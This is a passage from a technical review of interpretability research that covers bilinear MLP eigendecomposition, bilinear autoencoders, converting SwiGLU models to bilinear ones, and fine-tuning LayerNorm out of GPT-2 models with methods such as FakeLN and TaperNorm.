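In a deeper model, later blocks come between the MLPs and the unembedding. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the MLP inputs and outputs of a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, and used the resulting features as directions.

The paper's main example is a pair of output features in layer 4 that point in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the scores of words like "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises the scores of words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The paper calls the first the not-good feature because it makes "good" more likely after "not".

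The largest entries in the not-good feature's interaction matrix pair an input feature for negation with one that predicts negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the not-good feature depends on both being active. If the story so far makes "bad" likely and the current token is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good". The interaction between negation and an input feature for positive words has the opposite sign.

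This is the AND gate from the previous section, with sentiment and negation as its two inputs. The two large eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, instead of +½ and −½.

The two eigenvectors only partly reproduce the feature's activation. On tokens where the feature was active, the correlation between their approximation and the actual activation was 0.66, or 0.76 at large activation values, which corresponds to about 44 and 58 percent of the variance. All 512 eigenvectors would exactly reproduce the SAE encoder's output before its cutoff, so the shortfall comes from omitting the other 510. The evidence is also correlational, with no equivalent of the masks used in the image experiments.

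Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. The web summary *Bilinear Decomposition* by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) presents it as one extracted example and adds that they had not yet explored many possible uses. The circuit shows that a language model's weights can contain a readable gate, but not how common such gates are.

### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

Pearce and colleagues then measured how well a few eigenvectors predict the activations of SAE features in general. They used the TinyStories model and two models trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a dataset of web text. The FineWeb models have the layout of GPT-2 but with bilinear MLPs. One has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million. In each model, they studied an MLP about two thirds of the way through.

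A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65, and adding more raised it steadily. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75, which is surprisingly good given that they could have depended on hundreds of directions.

The averages cover only tokens on which the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues justify this by saying that large activations are the meaningful ones and that small fluctuations dominate the rest, which lowers the correlation. But this excludes errors where two eigenvectors predict a large value on a token where the feature is off. So the results are better evidence of how strongly a feature fires than of when it fires.

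The correlation also depends heavily on the SAE. On layer 12 of the larger FineWeb model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Normalized reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
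| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

"Loss recovered" measures how much of the model's prediction quality remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Loss recovered and reconstruction error each changed by only about 10 percent, while the correlation more than tripled.

The transformer's weights are the same in every row, so low rank depends on the chosen directions as well as the layer. Pearce and colleagues interpret the trend as a hidden transition as the SAE converges. In the shorter runs, the features fell into a high-correlation group and a low-correlation group, and the low group shrank with training. Under this interpretation, a well-trained SAE finds the directions that the layer computes, and low rank could serve as a check on aspects of SAE quality that the usual measures miss. This is plausible, but the correlation was still rising in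 the longest run, so we don't yet know where it would level off.

### What still depends on data

The phrase "directly from the weights" describes the analysis of the digit classifiers well, but the analysis of the deeper language models also relies on data. The SAEs that supply the output directions are trained on activations from about 150 million tokens. Pearce and colleagues also named the features by looking at the text that activates them most, and judged the approximations by running the model on text. Only the step from a given output direction to the pairs of inputs that drive it uses the weights alone.

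Pearce and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on SAEs as a limitation. They point out that gradient-based methods and transcoders also depend on data for this middle step, whereas an interaction matrix for a fixed direction is valid for any input. This is an advantage, although a feature that an SAE learned from stories may be the wrong one to study when the input is computer code.

Pearce and colleagues conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable even for large language models, but this claim goes further than their experiments support. They tested low-rank approximation at 335 million parameters and did not present a circuit at that scale.

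### Reruns and later uses

In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), Jason Abohwo at Yale and Thomas Mosen at EPFL repeated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST procedure with a modified layer. They put a mild nonlinear function back into one of the two projections to try to speed up training. The top eigenvectors again looked like digits and items of clothing, and a few eigenvalues again stood out. Averaged over five runs, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and none fell below 0.5. This supports the original image results, but with the extra function the eigenvectors no longer add up exactly to the layer's output.

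Other groups have applied the method to new tasks. Nema and colleagues trained bilinear and ordinary networks on modular arithmetic, where the correct interaction table is known, and found that only the bilinear networks recovered its structure. Dooms and colleagues could discard about 70 percent of the internal dimensions of their three-layer classifier of house-number digits with no loss of accuracy. Because the first two layers were nearly linear, they could also trace the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels, where the eigenvectors looked like typical digits.

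A stronger causal test comes from game-playing agents. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) adapts the decomposition to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. (Rigg also co-wrote the original papers.) The paper's agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Decomposing the final bilinear layer along the direction for each action gave many sizeable eigenvalues, but the agent still succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time with only one eigenvector kept per action.

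Oozeer and colleagues also report that two eigenvectors per channel were enough in the convolutional layers. This result carries little weight because each channel is a single product of two projections and so has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. To study how the agent represents the cheese, they needed an output direction inside the network. They got it by training a linear probe, a simple classifier of activations, on 4,000 mazes. The analysis therefore depends on data, as it does in the language models, but through a probe instead of an SAE.

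### Bilinear autoencoders

Two of the researchers have since used a bilinear layer to find features in an ordinary model. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) looked for concepts that do not lie along one direction. Years, for instance, may lie on a curve in a space of two or three dimensions, and a standard SAE can only cover that curve with many separate directions. The sum of two squared projections, (e₁·x)² + (e₂·x)², is constant on a circle, so one quadratic feature can capture the whole circle.

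A standard SAE reconstructs the activation vector x. A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, as a sum of learned matrices, each weighted by its feature's activation. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a width of 1,024, this table has over a million entries per token. Training doesn't require building the table, because the squared error depends only on the feature activations, the length of x and the dot products between the learned matrices, which take little compute.

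To look for curved structure, Dooms and Gauderis grouped features that the autoencoder tended to use together, combined each group into one interaction matrix, and projected activations onto its top three eigenvectors. In one group, the first digits of years formed a rough circle. They inspected about 50 candidates and presented the most interesting ones. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the candidates had some additional nonlinear structure.

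*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison more systematic on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. It trained one version whose features are single squared projections, one whose features combine a few, and one with no limit. Reconstruction improved in that order in every layer tested. Some of this is expected, since each version has more freedom than the last, so the number of dimensions the features use is more informative. In the middle version, five dimensions captured most of the typical feature. With no limit, features spread over nearly all dimensions, so the compact shapes appear only when the training setup imposes a limit.

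These autoencoders still depend on data because they learn from activations, and the weights that can be analyzed exactly are the autoencoder's own, not those of the Qwen model's MLPs. They do allow a precise check on how stable learned features are. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, the overall subspaces captured by autoencoders with similar settings matched by more than 90 percent, but individual features matched by only 15 to 50 percent. If the SAEs behind the language-model results vary as much, two researchers could start from the same bilinear layer, choose different output features and report circuits that are each exact but differ from one another. Deleting features and measuring how the model's predictions change would help decide between the circuits, but Dooms and colleagues leave that to future work.

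## What bilinear layers cost, trained from scratch or converted

Few widely used language models have bilinear layers. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Researchers who want a bilinear model must therefore train one from scratch or convert a SwiGLU model. In small language models trained from scratch, the bilinear version's loss is at most about 0.02 nats higher than SwiGLU's. Pearce and colleagues converted a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which left a gap of about 0.05 nats.

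### Training from scratch

The first comparison predates the interpretability work. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained versions of the encoder-decoder transformer T5 to fill in missing stretches of web text, changing only the MLPs. A gated layer has three weight matrices and an ordinary MLP has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden size of the gated layers from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter counts equal. The losses below are in nats per token, and the last two columns give scores on language-understanding benchmarks after fine-tuning.

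| MLP | Loss, 65,536 steps | Loss, 524,288 steps | SuperGLUE average | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 74.56 | 83.42 |

The bilinear model finished 0.029 nats ahead of ReLU and 0.012 behind SwiGLU. About 70 percent of SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU therefore came from multiplying two projections, which a bilinear layer also does. The bilinear model also beat the original GLU, which applies a sigmoid to one projection and reached 1.663.

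Shazeer did only one long training run per variant. Across four shorter runs of each variant, the standard deviation was 0.005 for the bilinear model and 0.010 for SwiGLU, so the final gap of 0.012 is not much larger than the variation between runs. The benchmark results, which Shazeer calls noisy, separate the two models even less clearly. SwiGLU did better on SuperGLUE, but the bilinear model had the highest SQuAD exact-match score of all eight variants.

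Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and attributed it to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood. Without a theory, it is hard to predict how the gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU changes with model size or the amount of data.

Pearce and colleagues made a similar comparison on TinyStories with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters. The third variant, ReGLU, is a gated layer that uses ReLU as its nonlinear function.

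| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the bilinear model's loss was 0.016 nats higher than SwiGLU's, which is about 1.6 percent higher perplexity. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent less data. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished because each SwiGLU step took longer, so the SwiGLU model saw less text. Pearce and colleagues say these results held at every size they tried, and conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage if data is abundant.

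They also warn that a more efficient implementation could change the second result. A GPU runs each operation as a small program called a kernel. A separate kernel for the nonlinear function has to read all the hidden units from memory and write them back. Fusing it with the multiplication that follows avoids most of that reading and writing. SwiGLU would then lose little time, and the comparison at equal time would look more like the one at equal data.

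Wider layers probably have the same effect. Abohwo and Mosen timed single gated layers and found that omitting the nonlinear function saved 8 to 21 percent of the time at a width of 256, but only about 2 percent at a width of 2,048. This is expected, since the time for matrix multiplications grows with the square of the width, while the time for the nonlinear function grows only in proportion to it. The near-tie at equal time may therefore be partly due to the model being only 512 wide.

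Abohwo and Mosen also trained four-layer TinyStories models with a width of 128. The bilinear version had a loss of 1.9065 and the SwiGLU version had a loss of 1.9042. This is weak evidence that the two perform equally well, because the models were so small that their sample stories barely make sense.

The gap was larger in the two-layer image classifiers. On MNIST, the bilinear network had about twice SwiGLU's test loss (0.143 against 0.073) but the same accuracy, 97.8 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, it was worse on both measures, with a loss of 0.567 against 0.361 and an accuracy of 84.6 percent against 86.8. ReGLU networks did about as badly as bilinear ones, so the lack of a nonlinear function can't fully explain the gap.

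Results from small language models may not carry over to larger ones. Bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs performed about equally well in training runs at about 500 million parameters, but *Training nGPT* (2026) reports that SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU, another simple alternative, grew as model size increased from 4 to 30 billion parameters.

### How a SwiGLU layer turns into a bilinear one

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* states that obtaining a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had already tried an alternative, which relies on an adjustable number in the Swish function:

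Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

SwiGLU models normally use β = 1. As β grows, Swish approaches ReLU, and at about 1.7 it approximates GELU. When β is 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and Swish becomes z/2, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) also notes. The values for two inputs show the change:

| z | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −1.00 |

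At β = 1, Swish nearly shuts off the hidden unit when z is −2. At β = 0, Swish is just z/2, so the unit is as strong at −2 as at 2, with the opposite sign, and the layer is bilinear apart from a factor of ½ that can be folded into the output matrix P.

Rewriting the function shows what the conversion removes:

Swish_β(z) = z/2 + (z/2) · tanh(βz/2)

The first term does not depend on β. The second, which is the part to be removed, is never negative and becomes zero when β reaches 0. With β = 1, the first term is 1.00 and the second is 0.76 at z = 2. The second term is relatively small for inputs close to zero, and at z = 0.2 it is only a tenth of the first.

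There is also an exact relation between the two kinds of layer. Let F(x) be the output of a SwiGLU layer without biases, and B(x) the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights. Since sigmoid(t) + sigmoid(−t) = 1,

F(x) + F(−x) = B(x)

Setting β to 0 therefore replaces the layer's output with the average of its outputs for x and −x, which discards everything that depends on the sign of x. In the blog post *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, guydar uses a version of this argument to show that if an eigenvector e produces a large output in a bilinear layer, then e or −e produces at least half as much in the matching SwiGLU layer. guydar proves this only for inputs that grow without limit, but the averaging relation holds for inputs of any size.

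This gives some reason to think that the eigenvectors of B are relevant to an unconverted SwiGLU model. But guydar points out that the SwiGLU layer may have even stronger directions that an eigendecomposition of B would not find.

### The TinyLlama conversion

Changing β in a trained model damages its predictions, so the model needs further training to recover. Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, an open 22-layer model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They used a single GPU and text from FineWeb.

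In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues compared two methods, each on about 105 million tokens. One set β to 0 in every layer at the start, and the other lowered it from 1 to 0 in equal steps throughout the run. Both reached the same loss. The paper gives these validation losses:

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU kept | 105 million | 2.294 |
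| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear models beat the original only because TinyLlama's pretraining data differed from FineWeb, so the fine-tuned SwiGLU model is the proper control. After 105 million tokens, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 nats higher than the control's. After 500 million tokens, it was 0.060 nats higher than that of the same SwiGLU model, whose loss had already levelled off at 105 million.

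For the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues ran a new version with 400 million tokens. They lowered β linearly to 0 over the first 30 percent of the tokens and trained the bilinear model on the rest. A control run on the same data kept β unchanged. The final gap between the two runs was about 0.05 nats, or 5 percent in perplexity, and it was still shrinking. They tried only this one schedule because they had limited compute, and they expect a better schedule and longer training to reduce the gap.

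That is little training for a model of this size, since 400 million tokens is about 0.013 percent of the number used to pretrain TinyLlama. But the workshop paper's claim that fine-tuning achieves the loss expected of a pretrained bilinear model is hard to check, because the paper doesn't compare the converted model with a bilinear TinyLlama trained from scratch. The remaining gap of 0.05 is also three to four times the gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU in the T5 and TinyStories comparisons. Those comparisons used different models and datasets, but the conversion seems to have been incomplete when training stopped.

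Pearce and colleagues did not report downstream benchmarks for the converted model. An average loss on web text could hide a larger decline in a particular skill, such as writing code, which was part of TinyLlama's pretraining.

They also did not test whether the converted model computes its predictions the same way as the original. The workshop paper warns that conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and recommends using and studying the bilinear model in its own right. Abrupt and gradual conversion reach the same loss, but this doesn't show that conversion preserves circuits, since models with different circuits can have the same loss. A more direct test would be to check whether a known circuit in the original model survives conversion.

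It is also unclear how readable the converted weights are. The language models that Pearce and colleagues decomposed were all bilinear from the start of training. TinyLlama was first trained with a nonlinear activation function, and brief fine-tuning may not give its weights the few large eigenvalues seen in the other models.

### Other ways to replace the nonlinear function

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the trained network alone and calculate the quadratic function that best approximates it. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, or a mixture of several, and choose the coefficients that minimize the average squared error. For a single ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the result is

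ReLU(z) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z²

The approximation explains about 97 percent of the variance in the unit's output, but it fits worse for unusual inputs. At z = −3, for example, it gives about 0.5, while ReLU gives 0.

On artificial data that imitated MNIST, Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximation explained over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs of an MNIST-trained ReLU network with one hidden layer. The exact quadratic solution for such data required too much computation, so they started from the solution for a simpler distribution and improved it by training. In a causal test of their simpler linear approximation, removing just four of its directions from the images brought the original network's accuracy below 50 percent.

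The formulas also cover gated layers such as SwiGLU, but Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. Errors could build up in a transformer because each layer's approximation would feed into the next. Belrose and Rigg also regard quadratics as the practical limit, since the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree n grows with the nth power of the input width.

Polynomial versions of much larger models exist, but they were built to run on encrypted data. Some forms of encryption let a server run a model on data it cannot read, but only through additions and multiplications, so every nonlinear function must be replaced by a polynomial. *Cachemir* (2026) does this for models including TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama 3 8B. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) approximates the nonlinear functions in all 32 layers of Llama 3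 8B, including those in attention and normalization. It cites earlier simulations in which errors of up to 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, did not worsen Llama's perplexity.

These polynomials closely approximate Swish rather than simplify it, so they don't make the weights easier to interpret. Even a polynomial of degree two gives the gated layer products of three inputs. A table of these products for a single output direction would be as large as a bilinear layer's full tensor.

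In *Rationally Linearized MLPs*, Sehanobish, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid high-degree polynomials by using ratios of polynomials, which, unlike polynomials, can level off for large inputs. They aim to speed up inference and test the method on language models, among others. Their layer multiplies a matrix computed from the weights by a list of features computed from the input. The features contain exponentials and cosines, so the result is not a table of input pairs either.

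A finding from another attempt to speed up models may be more useful for bilinear conversion. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) shows that inputs to the nonlinear function cluster in a narrow range in models such as Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and that a straight line approximates the function well within that range. In a SwiGLU layer, replacing Swish with a separate line az + b for each hidden unit would give (w·x)(a(v·x) + b), a bilinear unit with a bias. Fine-tuning could start from these fitted lines instead of from z/2 for every unit, and might then have less lost performance to recover. Inputs outside the narrow range would still be a problem, because rare, large activations can have a disproportionate effect on predictions.

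## How normalization is fine-tuned out of a trained model

LayerNorm divides by a number that stays within a fairly narrow range for most tokens, so Heimersheim thought a fixed number might work in its place. Each replacement is inexact and makes the model's predictions worse, so further training on OpenWebText (a public imitation of GPT-2's training text) lets the other weights adjust. Later researchers kept the replacement but changed how and when the model switches to it.

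### A constant in place of the standard deviation

Baroni and colleagues call the replacement layer FakeLN:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

The only change from LayerNorm is that σ̄ is the same for every token, so the whole layer, including the factor 1/σ̄, folds into the next layer's weights. The exact value of σ̄ matters mainly at the moment of the switch, because further training can adjust the gain γ to make up for any constant factor.

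Folding should leave the predictions unchanged, but rounding errors can make them appear to change. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a GPT-2-sized model that uses piecewise-linear functions in place of softmax and GELU. Somani wanted to prove properties of the model's circuits. The logits seemed to change a lot after folding because the arithmetic was low-precision. When Somani repeated the fold at higher precision, the logits matched the originals to within 0.0001 and the top prediction was always the same.

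GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so folding the final LayerNorm's map into the unembedding also requires storing the two matrices separately.

### Why removing every layer at once fails

When Heimersheim froze every σ at once and then fine-tuned the model, the loss either stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number. By comparison, a model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

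LayerNorm corrects errors of scale. If a token's residual vector becomes twice its usual size, LayerNorm cancels the doubling, but FakeLN passes it on. In an attention head, both queries and keys double, so the scores between two such tokens roughly quadruple, and the softmax puts more of its weight on a few positions. The value vectors that the head adds to the residual stream double too. If only one LayerNorm is frozen, the others still correct the scale and the model can adapt, but if all of them are frozen, errors build up from layer to layer.

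Some tokens have an unusual scale from the start. In GPT-2 Medium, attention in layer 3 increases the length of the first position's vector from about 500 to 3,600, making it nearly ten times as long as the vectors at other positions. Dividing it by a typical token's σ would produce an input several times too large. The end-of-text token, which marks the boundary between documents, also has a large scale. Baroni and colleagues warn that these differences can cause sudden jumps in the gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the weights.

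### One layer at a time

Heimersheim removed the normalization layers one by one. A GPT-2 block has a single LayerNorm before attention, but Heimersheim treated it as two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because the value path was more sensitive to the change. Each layer had two constants, measured on 16 passages, one for the first position and one for all other positions. The layers that feed the value vectors also used the first-position constant for end-of-text tokens.

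The best of five runs began with 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Heimersheim then removed the 12 MLP normalizers at intervals of 20 steps, starting from the first block. The 12 query-key normalizers followed at the same interval, and then the 12 value normalizers at intervals of 30 steps. The last removals were the final normalizer at step 1,040, the special constants for end-of-text tokens at step 1,060, and those for the first position at step 1,160. Each step covered about 490,000 tokens, so a typical run of 1,000 steps used about 500 million.

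The other runs suggest that not all of this caution was necessary:

- One run removed all 36 normalizers inside the blocks at step 50, with the final LayerNorm and the special constants still in place. It survived, but its loss on OpenWebText never dropped below 3.1, compared with 3.0 for the best run.
- Another removed the MLP normalizers together at step 50 and the value normalizers together at step 350, spacing out only those for queries and keys. It finished within 0.02 nats of the best run.
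- The most gradual run made 61 changes, counting the special constants, each at a different step. This avoided large spikes in the loss, but the final model was slightly worse than the best one.

The runs also differed in length and learning rate, so they are not a clean test of spacing.

### A faster schedule and a penalty on uneven scales

For all four sizes of GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues kept the order (MLP, query-key, value, final) and worked from the first block to the last within each group. A model with L blocks needs 3L + 1 removals, which makes 37 for GPT-2 Small with its 12 blocks and 145 for GPT-2 XL with its 48. The removals happen at these fine-tuning steps:

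| Normalizers | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 20, 22, … 42 | 50, 54, … 238 |
| Query-key | 44, 46, … 66 | 242, 246, … 430 |
| Value | 68, 71, … 101 | 434, 440, … 716 |
| Final | 104 | 722 |
| End of fine-tuning | 300 | 800 |

Removing the 37 normalizers from GPT-2 Small takes 84 steps from the first removal to the last. Heimersheim's best run took 840 steps to remove the same ones, with batches of nearly the same size.

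One addition that probably helped was keeping the constants up to date. Scales drift during fine-tuning, so an average measured at the start may be wrong by the time a normalization layer is removed. Baroni and colleagues recomputed the average σ on every batch and froze it when they removed the layer. For the two larger models, they used an exponential moving average, which combines many batches and gives the most weight to recent ones.

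The other addition was an auxiliary loss, an extra term that fine-tuning minimizes together with the prediction loss:

L_aux = λ · average over t of (σₜ − σ̂)²

Here σₜ is the standard deviation of token t's vector just before the final normalizer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target σ̂ is the average of σₜ over the batch, excluding first positions and end-of-text tokens, but the penalty applies to every position.

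For example, suppose four tokens have scales of 70, 10, 9 and 11, in that order. The target is 10, the mean of the last three, and the average squared difference from it across all four tokens is 900.5, nearly all of it from the first token. Training can reduce the penalty by bringing the first token's scale closer to the others. If the target had included the first token, it would have been 25, and the penalty would also have pushed up the scales of the other tokens.

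As the scales even out, one constant per layer fits all positions better, so this version needs no special constants. The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues applied it only before the final normalizer, because the output of every block passes through that point. An early version of their method, which lacked the penalty, worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models.

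The process can still fail. The largest jumps in loss came during the MLP removals, but exploding gradients, which can ruin a run, were most common during the value removals. This may be because attention weights always sum to one, which limits the effect of oversized queries and keys but not of oversized values. Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation, and the conference slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the causes of instability as an open question. GPT-2 Large and XL also needed considerable tuning of the training settings.

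The schedule could probably be simpler. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove the MLP or query-key normalizers from all blocks at once, and only the value normalizers always needed gaps between removals. If this holds for GPT-2 XL, the 145 removal steps could be reduced to 51. Heimersheim's run that removed all the value normalizers together seems to contradict the need for gaps, but the model still had the special constants at that point.

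Somani's experiment also removed normalization layer by layer, but in a model whose attention and MLP layers used functions other than softmax and GELU. Removal finished at step 3,400 of 5,000 and the loss rose by less than 0.01 nats, so removing normalization this way doesn't depend on softmax or GELU.

### One gate for all layers

Heimersheim had briefly tried fading out individual layers instead of switching them off. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the selected layers together. Their replacement layer, TaperNorm, is a weighted mixture of RMSNorm and a fixed scaling:

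TaperNorm(x; g) = g · γ ⊙ x/RMS(x) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ x

The gate g is a single number shared by every layer being removed. The layer is ordinary RMSNorm at g = 1, while at g = 0 it multiplies each entry by a constant and so can be folded into the next layer. Between these values, it is still nonlinear. The version for GPT-2 subtracts the mean in both parts, uses σ instead of the root mean square, and adds the bias β.

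Training starts with the gate g at 1 while each layer collects statistics about its inputs. When the taper begins, each layer computes its constant c, freezes it, and copies the gain γ into γ̃, with both gains remaining trainable. The gate then falls to 0 along a cosine curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle, and slowly again at the end.

The constant c is chosen to make the two parts of the formula agree as closely as possible when the taper begins. It minimizes the average squared distance between them, which gives

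c = E[‖γ ⊙ x‖²/RMS(x)] / E[‖γ ⊙ x‖²]

where E is the average over tokens and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If every entry of γ is 1, this simplifies to c = E[RMS(x)]/E[RMS(x)²]. For two tokens with scales 8 and 12, c is 10/104, so the fixed part divides by 10.4. A plain average, as in FakeLN, would divide by 10. The least-squares divisor is never smaller than the plain average, because it gives more weight to tokens with larger scales.

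For the same two tokens, the scale of the layer's output changes as follows:

| Gate g | Token with scale 8 | Token with scale 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Sequential removal moves one layer at a time from the top row to the bottom row, each in a single step, while TaperNorm moves every layer a little at each step.

Kanavalau and colleagues also changed the auxiliary loss. It has the same form as before, but its target is fixed at the average scale before the final normalizer, measured while g is still 1. If every token's scale doubles from 10 to 20, the target in Baroni and colleagues' penalty doubles too, so the penalty stays at zero, whereas a fixed target of 10 gives a penalty of 100λ.

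This difference matters most when the final normalizer is also removed, because the model can then keep lowering the prediction loss by making its vectors larger. A fixed target can act as a scale anchor, which stops this growth. Internal-Taper, the default version of the method, avoids the problem by keeping the final normalizer. Only the other version, All-Taper, produces an LN-free model.

The gate also works during pretraining, at least in small models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained TinyStories models with 1 to 30 million parameters, keeping g at 1 for the first 5 percent of steps and lowering it to 0 over the rest. Even with every normalizer removed, the final losses were within 2 percent of those of ordinary models.

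### How the methods compare

| | Heimersheim | Baroni and colleagues | Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals in GPT-2 Small | 37, plus special constants | 37 | One gradual change |
| Removals in GPT-2 XL | Not tried | 145 | One gradual change |
| Initial constant | Average from 16 passages | Batch or moving average at removal | Least-squares fit when the taper begins |
| Main schedule settings | Order and timing of each removal | Start and gap for each group | Start and end of the taper |
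| Normalization left at the end | None | None | Final LayerNorm by default, none in All-Taper |

The single gate has fewer settings and is easier to set up, but the GPT-2 experiments do not show how much tuning it would need on a new model. Kanavalau and colleagues reused Baroni and colleagues' training settings and tapered the gate over roughly the same steps as the sequential removals. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, the gate falls between steps 50 and 700. The experiments were not designed to test whether the method could finish sooner.

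It is also unclear whether simultaneous removal depends on the gradual gate, the fixed-target loss, or both. All the GPT-2 runs used both, while Heimersheim's failed attempt to freeze everything at once used neither, so comparing these experiments cannot separate the two effects.

### Dynamic Tanh and Derf

Another line of work replaces normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately. It removes the need to compute a mean or standard deviation for each token, but the result is still nonlinear. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced the best-known example, Dynamic Tanh:

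DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The S-shaped function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The scale α is one learned number per layer.

The idea came from plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorms against their outputs. For each token, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/σ. Tokens with larger entries tend to have a larger σ and so a flatter line, and in deeper layers the lines together form an S. About 99 percent of the points lie in the nearly straight middle part. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that normalization is important because it squashes the remaining extreme values. During training, α closely follows one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it partly normalizes them, using the same scale for all tokens.

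*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by decoupling the vector's entries. It also derives a related function, based on an inverse square root, that treats outliers more like normalization does.

Dynamic Tanh solves one of the problems that normalization causes for interpretability, because the entries no longer affect each other through a shared scale. In the earlier example, changing the input from (3, 1) to (3, 7) cut RMSNorm's first output by more than half. With Dynamic Tanh and α = 0.2, the first output stays at 0.54. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of how SAE features interact in toy language models, uses Dynamic Tanh to make it practical to compute the MLP block's Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to a small change in each input.

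However, Dynamic Tanh cannot be folded into the next layer, because tanh is nonlinear. Each entry of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from many components. The power series of tanh begins z − z³/3, so applying it to that sum introduces products of three or more contributions. A bilinear layer placed after it would no longer have an exact table of pairwise interactions between those contributions. Baroni and colleagues make a similar objection, that Dynamic Tanh is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

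Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function of the same kind and settled on Derf:

Derf(x) = γ ⊙ erf(αx + s) + β

The error function, erf, is another S-shaped curve, and s is a learned shift. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained from scratch, Derf matched LayerNorm's loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. Zhu and colleagues used Dynamic Tanh to train much larger LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the losses stayed within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm. For weight-based analysis, Derf has the same drawback as Dynamic Tanh.

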